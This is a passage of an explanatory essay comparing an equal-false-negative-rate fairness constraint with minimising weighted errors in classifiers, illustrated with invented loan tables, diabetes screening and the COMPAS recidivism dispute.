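# Equal false negative rates as a constraint on a classifier, compared with minimising weighted errors

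## Classifiers, error rates and base rates

A lender that uses credit scores to decide on loans will reject some people who would have repaid, and it may reject a larger share of them in one group than in another. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) documented such a case with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan. About 82 percent of people with that score did not fall 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. With the same cutoff for everyone, black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did not default.

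One response is to accept such a gap, provided the lender has weighed its mistakes properly. Refusing a good borrower costs something, and lending to a person who defaults usually costs more. The lender assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and picks the rule with the lowest total. The other response also minimises this total, but only among rules that miss the same share of deserving people in every group. Hardt and his co-authors named this condition equal opportunity. It is also known as the equal-FNR constraint, after the false negative rate, the share of deserving people whom a rule misses.

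A lender that could predict perfectly which borrowers will default would make no errors, so it would both equalise false negative rates across groups and minimise weighted errors. The two goals can conflict only when prediction is imperfect, and the case for choosing one over the other depends on how errors are counted.

### Counting the mistakes

A classifier is a rule that takes what is known about a person and returns a yes or a no. In the lending case, a person is positive (Y = 1) if they would repay and negative (Y = 0) if they would default. An applicant who would repay is a true positive if the lender grants the loan and a false negative if the lender refuses it. An applicant who would default is a false positive if the lender grants the loan and a true negative if the lender refuses it.

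The counts below are invented. Two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and the lender's score takes only three values.

| Score | Decision | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | lend | 540 | 60 | 270 | 30 |
| 0.6 | refuse | 150 | 100 | 195 | 130 |
| 0.2 | refuse | 30 | 120 | 75 | 300 |
| All | | 720 | 280 | 540 | 460 |

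The base rate (π) is the share of a group that is truly positive. It is 72 percent in group A and 54 percent in group B. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of true positives that the classifier rejects, or FN / (FN + TP). Group A has 720 people who would repay, and the lender refuses 180 of them, so its FNR is 25 percent. Group B has 540 people who would repay, and the lender refuses 270 of them, so its FNR is 50 percent. Some authors instead report the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the FNR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true negatives that the classifier accepts, or FP / (FP + TN). It is 21 percent in group A (60 of 280) and 6.5 percent in group B (30 of 460).

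So a rule that treats applicants with equal scores the same way is twice as likely to turn away a creditworthy member of group B as a creditworthy member of group A, and much less likely to approve a would-be defaulter from group B than one from group A.

The false negative rate is a share of the people who are truly positive, and the false positive rate is a share of those who are truly negative. Other measures use the people who received a given decision as the denominator. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) lists among these the false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP), which is the share of accepted people who turn out to be negative. In the table it is 10 percent in both groups (60 of 600 and 30 of 300), so anyone who mistook it for the false positive rate would miss the gap between the groups' false positive rates. The confusion is common enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia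 of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with the false discovery rate's denominator.

An invented table also shows whether refused applicants would have repaid. A real lender sees only whether its own borrowers repay, so any false negative rate for lending depends on an inference about the people it refused. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an example in which researchers inferred how rejected applicants would have handled a mortgage from how they had kept up with other debts, such as car loans.

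### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers of this kind work in two steps. They first give each person a risk score (p), the estimated probability that the person is positive, given what is known about them. The name is awkward in lending, where a high p means a safe borrower. They then compare the score with a threshold and return a yes if the score is at or above it. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt call this a threshold classifier in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an online companion to the 2016 paper. In the table, any threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.9 gives the same decisions, and the threshold used here is 0.8.

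A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in any one group with score p, a share p is truly positive. The invented score meets this condition. Of the applicants with a score of 0.9, 540 of 600 repay in group A and 270 of 300 in group B, which is 90 percent in both groups. For scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the repayment rates are 60 and 20 percent in both groups. Once a loan officer knows an applicant's score, knowing the group adds no information about the chance of repayment. The false negative rates still differ because half of group B's creditworthy members, but only a quarter of group A's, have scores of 0.6 or 0.2, where the lender cannot tell them apart from defaulters with the same score.

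Real scores can fail this test. Gies College of Business (2025) reports a study by Liu and Liang in which women received credit scores 6 to 8 points lower than men after controls for payment history, amounts owed and length of credit history. Yet at the same score, women defaulted no more often than men, and in some comparisons less often. A lender that applies a single threshold to such a score refuses some women who are better risks than men it accepts. Even a lender that only wanted to minimise its costs would want to correct this, because it is losing good business, so the two instructions do not conflict over a gap with this origin. The harder cases are those in which the score is calibrated and the gap remains.

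Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the lender in the table lowers its threshold to 0.5, group A's FNR falls from 25 to 4 percent while its FPR rises from 21 to 57 percent. Group B's FNR falls from 50 to 14 percent and its FPR rises from 6.5 to 35 percent. Refusing everyone gives an FNR of 100 percent and an FPR of zero, and lending to everyone gives the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots all these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. A lender can also reach error rates between those of two thresholds by choosing at random among applicants who score between them. Each group has its own curve, and a more informative score pushes the curve up and to the left, so that the FNR is lower at any given FPR. A low curve therefore means that the score predicts poorly for that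 group, and Hardt and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign that the group defaults more. In their credit data, the scores were most accurate for white people.

Both instructions amount to ways of ordering from these menus. A lender that only minimises cost takes the cheapest point on each group's curve and lets the false negative rates fall where they may. Under the equal-FNR constraint it may choose only points at the same height on every curve. (Equalized odds, a stronger requirement, demands equal false positive rates as well.)

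In the invented example, the lender could meet the constraint by lending to 225 of the 325 people in group B with a score of 0.6, chosen by lot. Another 135 people would repay, another 90 would default, and group B's FNR would fall to 25 percent. The lender could also meet the constraint by refusing 200 of the 600 people in group A with a score of 0.9, again chosen by lot, which would raise that group's FNR to 50 percent. The lender's choice between them depends on the costs it has assigned to a refusal and a default.

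### Which outcome counts as positive

The mathematics doesn't determine which outcome counts as positive. Analysts who see their job as spotting bad loans often label default as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. A creditworthy applicant whom the lender refuses becomes a false positive, and a defaulter who gets a loan becomes a false negative. With the same table and the same decisions, group A now has an FNR of 21 percent and group B has one of 6.5 percent. Equalising these rates would ensure that the same share of defaulters got loans in each group, but it would not directly limit the gap in refusal rates between the two groups' creditworthy applicants, which prompted the complaint.

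The meaning of "equal false negative rates" depends on which class is called positive. Hardt and colleagues think of Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. That wording fits medicine badly, because having a disease is not an advantage. A convention that covers both cases is to call a person positive if they should receive what the classifier is used to allocate. In lending, this is an applicant who would repay. In screening, it is a patient who has the disease and needs the test, and in decisions about release from jail, it is a defendant who would not reoffend. A false negative is then a person who should have been selected but was not.

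### The COMPAS dispute

The choice of label has caused most trouble in criminal justice, because the best-known figures there use the opposite label. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe that rates defendants' risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues alleged that the tool was biased against black defendants.

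"Machine Bias" opens with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is black and was 18, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. She had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record, and she scored 8, a high risk of reoffending. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools from a hardware store. He had earlier convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and he scored 3, a low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for another theft.

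Two cases prove little about a scoring system. The main evidence for the charge is the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters treated any score above the "low" band (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending, and checked the predictions against arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45 percent) had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). Among those who did reoffend, 532 of 1,901 black defendants (28 percent) had a low score, compared with 461 of 966 white defendants (48 percent).

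ProPublica's positive class was reoffending, so under its labels Borden is a false positive and white defendants have the higher false negative rate. Demanding equal false negative rates under those labels would mean demanding that the tool catch white reoffenders as often as black ones. That demand is coherent, but few readers of the article came away with it. They were angered by the 45 and 23 percent figures, which are false negative rates only if the positive class is defendants who would not reoffend and a low-risk rating is the positive prediction.

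Defenders of the tool replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded that the article rested on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. The tool does well when reoffending rates are compared among defendants with similar scores. In ProPublica's own counts, 63 percent of black defendants with a higher-risk score later reoffended, compared with 59 percent of white defendants with such a score. These rates are close, and the difference, if anything, suggests bias against white defendants rather than black ones.

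Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's sample, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the mistake substantially lowers the base rate and the share of high scorers who reoffend. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among non-reoffenders or only among reoffenders, and adding members to one class has little effect on a rate calculated within it. The gap in these rates that Angwin and her colleagues reported therefore remains.

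Each side had correctly computed a different quantity. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 percent of white defendants. Computer scientists soon proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot, except in unusual cases, be calibrated within groups and also have equal error rates across them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the controversy with starting the literature on algorithmic fairness. Specialists in educational testing had discussed similar criteria since the 1960s, but the public began arguing about gaps in error rates only after ProPublica published its counts.

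## The case for pricing errors and minimising their sum

ProPublica compared how often COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants. Someone who minimises weighted errors instead starts with a single defendant, patient or loan applicant, and works out which decision about that person has the lower expected weighted error. Differences between groups result from these individual decisions. Defenders of this approach acknowledge the differences, but argue that removing them often leaves people in every group worse off.

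### The cost-minimising threshold

The decision-maker first assigns a weight α to each false negative and a weight β to each false positive. For a lender, α is the loss from refusing a person who would have repaid, and β is the loss from lending to a person who defaults. The goal is to find the rule with the smallest expected loss, which is α times the number of false negatives plus β times the number of false positives, averaged over the population.

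Take one applicant with risk score p, here the probability of repayment. If the lender refuses, it makes a mistake with probability p, so refusing costs αp on average. If the lender says yes, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at an average cost of β(1 − p). Saying yes is at least as cheap when

β(1 − p) ≤ αp,

which rearranges to

p ≥ β/(α + β).

Suppose a default costs four times as much as a refused good loan. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.8, the same one the lender used in the invented loan table. At a score of 0.6, refusing an applicant costs 0.6 on average and lending costs 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the lender refuses. At a score of 0.9, refusing costs 0.9 and lending costs 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the lender approves the loan.

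The total cost is the sum of each person's cost, and no person's cost depends on what happens to anyone else. Choosing the lower-cost decision for each person therefore gives the lowest total. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general rule that, for any table of costs, the best prediction is the class with the lowest expected cost.

The threshold β/(α + β) depends only on the ratio of the weights, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Equal weights give a threshold of 0.5, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the threshold drops below 0.5 when false negatives have the larger weight. The base rate does not appear in the formula, and *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) points out that the weights alone determine the threshold, whatever the data look like. A group with a high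 base rate will have more members above the same threshold.

The weights must also include the consequences of correct decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derived the threshold with separate terms for the benefits of correct decisions and the losses from wrong ones. It reduces to the formula above if α is the full difference in value between the right and wrong decisions about a positive person, and β is the same difference for a negative person. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a much longer version under the same title, gave the example of a diabetes test where early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test. A needless test wastes one unit. A missed case loses 49 units, the 50 from early treatment minus one for the test. The threshold is 1/(49 + 1), so a doctor should test anyone with at least a 2 percent chance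 of having the disease.

### Reading prices off thresholds

A threshold t minimises expected cost only if α/β = (1 − t)/t, so anyone who knows the threshold can work out the price ratio that would justify it.

In diabetes screening, a positive is a person who has diabetes, and a yes is a decision to give a blood test. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used a risk threshold of 1.5 percent, based on medical research suggesting that patients above it typically benefit from the test. Dividing 98.5 by 1.5 gives about 66, so the threshold makes sense if missing a case is about 66 times as bad as testing someone without the disease.

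For prime-rate loans, by contrast, Hardt and colleagues inferred that a bad loan costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing a good one. They based this on the 82 percent repayment rate at the usual cutoff score of 620.

Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss a rule that detains defendants who have at least a 25 percent chance of committing a violent crime, which they interpret as being willing to detain four people to prevent one such crime. If a positive is a defendant who would not commit a violent crime, the rule releases people whose probability p of being positive is above 75 percent, and it counts a mistaken release three times as much as a mistaken detention. The two ratios are consistent because, of four people detained right at the threshold, one would have committed a violent crime and three would not.

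When a threshold is close to zero, a small change in it greatly changes the implied ratio between the weights of the two errors. Lowering the screening threshold from 1.5 to 1 percent raises the ratio from 66 to 99, whereas lowering the loan threshold from 82 to 80 percent only reduces it from 4.6 to 4. A medical committee that argues over half a percentage point may therefore be arguing over whether a missed case is 50 percent worse than it had assumed.

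### Expected cost is not a weighted sum of rates

It is easy to confuse expected cost with α × FNR + β × FPR, which looks much the same. But a rate is a share of a class, and the two classes usually differ in size. As Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) write it, expected loss multiplies each error rate by the size of its class as well as by its cost. In a group with base rate π, the expected cost per person is

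απ × FNR + β(1 − π) × FPR.

The weighted sum of rates, α × FNR + β × FPR, leaves out π and 1 − π. It is computed in each group and averaged by group size, and minimising it leads to a different rule.

To see why, take a group of n people, of whom nπ are positive. Refusing a member with score p adds p/(nπ) to the group's false negative rate on average. Accepting that member adds (1 − p)/(n(1 − π)) to its false positive rate. Multiplying by the weights and cancelling n, the decision-maker should say yes when β(1 − p)/(1 − π) ≤ αp/π, or

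p/(1 − p) ≥ (β/α) × π/(1 − π).

In the same form, the expected-cost rule is p/(1 − p) ≥ β/α, without the factor π/(1 − π). That factor is the group's odds of being positive, so including it makes the cutoff rise with the group's base rate. With equal weights, the cutoff then equals the base rate, which in the loan table would be 0.72 for group A and 0.54 for group B. An applicant with a score of 0.6 would get a loan in group B and a refusal in group A, although 60 percent of such applicants repay in either group. A lender that minimised expected cost with equal weights would use a threshold of 0.5 and lend to both.

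The weighted sum gives the positives in each group a total weight proportional to the group's size, however few positives there are, so each one counts for more when there are fewer. Minimising this sum is the same as minimising expected cost with a weight of α/π on each missed positive and β/(1 − π) on each wrongly accepted negative, where π is the share of positives in the group. The weights therefore differ between groups with different values of π.

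The weighted sum is attractive because minimising it sometimes removes the gap in error rates between groups. By Bayes' rule, the odds p/(1 − p) are the group's prior odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by a likelihood ratio L, which measures how much more common the person's evidence is among the group's positives than among its negatives. Substituting this into the weighted-sum rule cancels the base rate and leaves L ≥ β/α. If the evidence has the same distribution among the positives of every group, and the same distribution among the negatives, this cutoff selects the same share of positives in every group and the same share of negatives, so each error rate is equal across groups.

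A hypothetical medical test shows the effect. It works the same way in two groups, but half of group C has the disease, compared with only a fifth of group D.

| Test result | Share of people with the disease | Share of people without it | L | p in group C | p in group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% | 56% |
| Middling | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 57% | 25% |
| Low | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 14% | 4% |

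With equal weights, minimising the weighted sum means treating everyone with a high or middling result, which gives both groups a false negative rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 40 percent. Minimising expected cost means treating everyone whose probability of being ill is at least 50 percent. That includes people with middling results in group C but not in group D, so group D's false negative rate rises to 50 percent. But group D has far fewer errors in total. Per 1,000 members, the expected-cost rule makes 180 errors and the weighted-sum rule makes 340, because the weighted-sum rule finds 80 more cases by treating 240 more people who are well.

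The result depends on the raw test results having the same distribution across groups within each class. The calibrated probabilities in the last two columns do not meet this condition, and cannot when base rates differ. Raw results do not always meet it either. In the loan table, minimising the weighted sum with equal weights gives false negative rates of 25 percent in group A and 14 percent in group B, so the gap has changed direction. The false positive rates are 21 percent in group A and 35 percent in group B.

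Minimising expected cost is even less likely to produce equal false negative rates. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, worked out when it does so at every ratio of costs, for two groups and a single feature that follows a normal distribution within each class. The rates are equal if and only if the groups have the same base rate and the feature separates positives from negatives in the same way in both groups (the same distance between the class averages, in standard deviations, and the same ratio of spreads).

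Engineers sometimes adopt the weighted sum without calling it that. Sharma and colleagues discuss a popular method by Kamiran and Calders that weights training examples so that every group has the same base rate in the reweighted data. Minimising expected cost on those data is mathematically the same as minimising a weighted sum of rates on the original data. If the classifier has access to group membership, groups with different base rates get different cutoffs, even if the engineer did not intend this.

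### Treating equal risks alike

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their co-authors have given the most developed defence of the single threshold. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson et al., 2017), they considered judges who decide whom to detain before trial. They wrote p for the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c for the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Each detention has an expected benefit of p and a cost of c, so the value of a rule is the sum of p − c over the people it detains. That sum is largest when the judge detains everyone with p ≥ c and nobody else.

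They prove that this is the best possible rule, even compared with rules that use race or lotteries. It is also the only best rule if the risk scores spread over the whole range without bunching at single values. The proof takes one line for the unconstrained case. Most of it shows that the best rule under a fairness constraint generally needs a separate threshold for each group. One constraint they study, predictive equality, requires equal detention rates among defendants who would not commit a violent crime. This is the equal-FNR constraint if those defendants are treated as the positive class.

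The result still holds when the number of jail places is fixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) also proved that minimising crime under this limit is equivalent to choosing some value of c. The judge should detain the highest-risk people first until the places are full, and the risk of the last person detained is the implied value of c.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that when a score is calibrated within groups, a decision-maker who cares only about losses would apply the cutoff β/(α + β) to everyone, even if they also knew each person's group. But COMPAS, like the credit scores that rated women too low, is not calibrated by sex. In Broward County, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a single cutoff would hold women to a stricter standard. Supporters of the single threshold therefore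 want to apply it to the true risk, even if estimating that risk means using sex or race as an input.

The moral argument for a single threshold is that "all individuals are held to the same standard, irrespective of race", as the 2017 paper puts it. With thresholds that differ by race, a judge may release a black defendant and detain a white defendant who is equally risky. The white defendant could fairly ask why, and the answer would have to refer to other people's error rates. The paper predicts that American courts would subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard of review.

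Corbett-Davies and Goel connect this to taste-based discrimination, which the economist Gary Becker described in 1957 as giving up profit to avoid dealing with certain people. A lender that applies one well-chosen threshold to accurate scores gives up no profit on any group, so it cannot be discriminating in that sense. A lender that demands a higher chance of repayment from black applicants turns away loans it expects to make money on.

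The argument is even stronger in medicine, because the same patient bears the burden of the test and the harm of a missed disease. A doctor who tests everyone with an estimated risk above 1.5 percent does what each patient would want, given that risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2023) conclude that in such cases the best policy for each individual is also the best for the population. Equalising false negative rates would require raising the threshold for some groups and lowering it for others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues write that doctors would then refuse tests to some people who could expect to benefit and give them to others who could expect to be worse off. They consider this hard to justify by its consequences.

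The argument that the same threshold is best for both the individual and the population is less convincing outside medicine. A defendant with a 30 percent risk gains nothing from being jailed, whatever the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that much of the harm and benefit stays within a community. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, and a borrower who defaults pays fees and finds it harder to borrow again. If so, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each community. But a benefit to the community does little for a jailed defendant who would have stayed out of trouble.

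None of these authors expects the single threshold to equalise error rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2023) proved that for almost every combination of risk distributions, no policy that maximises utility gives every group the same false positive rate. Swapping the labels gives the same result for false negative rates. A tiny change in the distributions would eliminate the exceptions.

They also concede that agreement about costs is "perhaps the exception rather than the rule", and consider a college whose admissions committee disagrees about how much academic preparation to trade for diversity. Several popular definitions of fairness lead the college to a policy that every member should reject, because some alternative would make the class both better prepared and more diverse. This result covers more demanding definitions, such as a causal version of equalized odds, so it does not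 settle the case against equal false negative rates. A constraint on a single error rate leaves the college more freedom, and the authors accept that sometimes no alternative beats a policy satisfying such a constraint on both counts.

### Who sets the prices?

All of this takes α and β as given, and critics can reasonably ask where they come from. The ratio of 4.6 for prime-rate loans includes only the lender's losses, not what a refused borrower loses. If being refused hurts a good borrower as much as it hurts the lender, and both losses count equally, then α doubles, the ratio falls to about 2.3, and the threshold falls from 82 to about 69 percent. This calculation ignores any harm that a default does to the borrower. Both thresholds minimise expected cost, but they differ in whose losses the lender includes. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a bank's best threshold may differ from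 society's, but add that a threshold rule is still optimal once someone has decided how to balance the two.

Using a single pair of weights also means assuming that a given error is equally bad whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) observe that jailing the only carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone without dependants. In principle, each person could have their own α and β, and so their own threshold, but individual harms are hard to estimate, so the 2017 analysis gave everyone the same weights. It also left out long-term effects, including the possibility that lending more to minorities would make up for past under-investment in their communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detaining black defendants might do society more harm than detaining white defendants, which could justify different thresholds for the two groups. So the theorem supports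 a single threshold only if we assume that the weights are the same across groups.

The usual reply to doubts about the weights is that nobody can avoid them. Any threshold implies a ratio between the weights of the two kinds of error, so a bank that uses a credit score cutoff of 620 because other banks do has still implicitly weighted refusing a good borrower against lending to one who defaults. Writing the ratio down at least gives other people something to dispute. Patients and doctors are more likely to challenge a hospital that says a missed case is 66 times as bad as a needless test than one that announces only the equivalent cutoff of 1.5 percent.

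This reply shows that a relative weight on the errors always exists, but not that anyone has justified it. If a threshold comes from habit or from the number of places available, the ratio calculated from it is not evidence of what anyone values. In their main analysis of Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) did not argue for a value of c. They set the detention rate at 30 percent, to match the share of defendants that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk, and that rate determined c. The 25 percent threshold in the 2018 paper is an assumption.

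One way to find better-founded weights for errors is to ask people. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 144 Americans, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, about an imaginary city with equal numbers of black and white residents. The city had a limited budget for free rides to court, which keep people from being jailed for missing a hearing. Black residents lived farther away on average, so their rides cost more, and the policy that prevented the most jailings gave most of the rides to white residents. Only 19 percent of respondents chose it. The most popular option divided the rides in proportion to the population, although more people would go to jail overall. Most of these respondents cared about how the losses were divided between the groups as well as the total, and a single α and β for everyone cannot represent that preference.

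## The case for requiring equal false negative rates

Requiring equal false negative rates is one way to address concerns about how errors are divided between groups while still using a single pair of error weights for everyone.

### The constrained problem

Let w be a group's share of the population and π its base rate. The lender's task is to minimise the sum, over all groups, of

w × [απ × FNR + β(1 − π) × FPR],

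subject to the FNR being the same in every group. The sum is the expected cost from the unconstrained problem, split by group.

Hardt and colleagues wrote the condition in terms of true positive rates, as Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1), where Ŷ is the decision, Y is the true outcome and A is the group. They reached it by weakening equalized odds, which allows the decision to depend on a person's group only through Y. Equalized odds therefore also requires the two groups to have equal rates of Ŷ = 1 among people with Y = 0.

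Equal opportunity can be criticised because it does not limit false positives. A lender could satisfy it by lending to everyone, since every group would then have a false negative rate of zero. But the lender would still pay for the defaults. If refusing a good borrower costs one unit and a default costs four, lending to all 2,000 applicants in the invented loan table would cost 2,960 units. The best unconstrained rule would cost 810, and the best rule with equal false negative rates would cost 910.

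The constraint still allows the lender's false positive rates to differ between groups. This matters little if the complaint is that deserving people were turned away, and more if wrongly accepting someone also harms that person. *Fairness*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, describes equal opportunity as a measure for cases with a clear-cut preferred label, and suggests equalized odds when both labels matter equally.

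Hardt and his co-authors wanted an alternative to demographic parity, which requires the same acceptance rate in every group, because they saw two problems with it. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the acceptance rates match. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. In the loan table, a lender who could foresee every default would accept 72 percent of group A and 54 percent of group B, which would violate demographic parity but satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds.

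Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) developed much the same idea at the same time in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. Anti-discrimination law typically distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision changes with a person's sex or race, from disparate impact, in which outcomes disproportionately hurt one group. Zafar and colleagues added "disparate mistreatment", in which a classifier makes errors at different rates in different groups. They suggested equalising false negative rates for loans and false positive rates for pretrial decisions, because jailing an innocent person may be worse than releasing a guilty one. If a positive is a defendant who would not reoffend, the second suggestion also means equalising false negative rates.

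They illustrated the three ideas with six imaginary pedestrians whom the police might stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. A positive here is a person who has a weapon. Under one rule, the police stop anyone who has a bulge in their clothing or is near a crime scene. This rule treats people with the same features alike, but it catches both armed men and only one of the two armed women. Another rule has equal error rates for men and women, but under it the police stop a woman with a bulge and let a man with the same features go. Defenders of the single threshold object to this kind of difference in treatment.

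### Points at the same height

Since the constraint requires points at the same height on every group's ROC curve, the lender only has to decide on the height.

For each group, the cost of reaching a given height is a convex function, because each step up the curve means accepting riskier applicants. The sum of these functions is also convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. Hardt and colleagues use a ternary search, which compares the cost at two trial heights, discards the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats.

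In the loan table, the lender can equalise the false negative rates at 25 percent by lending more in group B, or at 50 percent by lending less in group A. Which option is cheaper depends on the cost of a default.

| Cost of one default | No constraint | Both FNRs at 25% | Both FNRs at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 630 | 675 | 770 |
| 4 units | 810 | 1,035 | 910 |

When a default costs two units, the cheapest way to satisfy the constraint is to lend more in group B. When it costs four, the cheapest way is to lend less in group A, which helps nobody in group B. The cheapest option changes at about 2.9 units. Both options satisfy the constraint equally well.

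The lender in this example has to draw lots because its score takes only three values. With a continuous score, some threshold gives each possible false negative rate, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. In the credit-score data, the thresholds that equalised false negative rates fell between those that maximised profit and those that equalised acceptance rates.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Their ROC curves might meet only at the ends, where the lender accepts everyone or no one. To reach a shared point anywhere else, the lender then has to flip a weighted coin for people in a group who score between two thresholds, which moves that group to a point below its own curve.

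Under equalised odds, the available points are those that lie under every group's ROC curve, so at each false positive rate, the group with the lowest curve sets the limit. If a lender can predict repayment well for white applicants but badly for black applicants, it must discard some of what it knows about the white applicants. Under equal opportunity, it can keep using the better predictions and will have a lower false positive rate among white applicants.

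### Adjusting an existing score

A lender can satisfy either condition without building a new model. Hardt and colleagues take any existing score and choose thresholds for each group. The lender needs to know how scores and outcomes are distributed in each group to set the thresholds, but needs only an applicant's score and group to apply them.

If the score is the true risk, the best rule with equal false negative rates can always be based on risk and group alone. True risk here means the best estimate that anyone could make from the available information. The proof starts with an arbitrary classifier that uses an applicant's whole file. A second decision-maker, who sees only the applicant's true risk and group, could draw at random the file of someone with the same risk and group and apply the classifier to that file. Given the risk and group, the applicant's chance of being positive does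 not depend on anything else in the file. The imitation therefore has the same error rates in each group as the original, and the same expected cost.

Real scores only approximate the true risk. For losses between 0 and 1, Hardt and colleagues proved that a rule built from an approximate score has an average loss at most 2√2 × d higher than that of the best constrained rule. Here d measures how far the approximate score is from the true risk. It is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of people whose approximate score is above the threshold and the share whose true risk is above it, with the shares calculated separately for the positives and negatives of each group.

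A poor score can make d large. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, cite earlier work showing that adjustment after training can miss the best accuracy available under equalized odds, and they suspect that other fairness conditions have the same problem. Hardt and his co-authors themselves recommend trying better features and more data first, and adjusting the thresholds only when those options have run out.

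Recent work gives the thresholds as explicit formulas. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, treat two groups and equal error costs, so that the unconstrained threshold is 1/2. Let q₁ be the share of the whole population that is positive and belongs to the group with the higher true positive rate, and let q₀ be the corresponding share for the other group. The thresholds under the constraint are then

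1/(2 − λ/q₁) and 1/(2 + λ/q₀).

Both thresholds use the same Lagrange multiplier, λ. At λ = 0, both are 1/2. As λ grows, the better-served group's threshold rises, the other group's falls, and the gap in true positive rates shrinks. Only the λ that closes the gap remains to be computed, and a bisection search finds it by repeatedly halving the range. For example, if the groups are equally large and have base rates of 60 and 40 percent, then q₁ is 0.3 and q₀ is 0.2, and λ = 0.06 gives thresholds of about 56 and 43 percent.

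Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first use an existing model's ROC curves to choose the best permitted point for each group. They then look for thresholds that produce those points while changing as few of the model's decisions as possible. When the only constraint is equal false negative rates, the first step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. They warn that estimates of group thresholds can be very sensitive to noise, and that small samples can make the constraints impossible to satisfy. Thresholds are therefore hardest to set for a small minority group.

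All these methods use a person's group when making the decision, which the law may forbid. Zafar and colleagues instead impose the constraint during training, so the finished classifier does not need the person's group as an input. Constraining error rates directly would make the training problem non-convex, so they limit the covariance between group membership and each misclassified person's distance from the classifier's dividing line. This is a substitute for equal error rates and does not guarantee them.

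### Equal prospects for people who qualify

The moral argument for the constraint starts with people who are refused a loan they would have repaid. Two applicants who would both repay are alike in the respect that matters to a lender, so their group should not affect their chances of getting a loan.

A defender of the single threshold could make much the same argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the principle of treating like cases alike supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute, because people can be alike in their outcomes or in their scores. Someone who wants equal false negative rates compares people who would in fact repay, while a defender of the single threshold compares people who look equally likely to repay.

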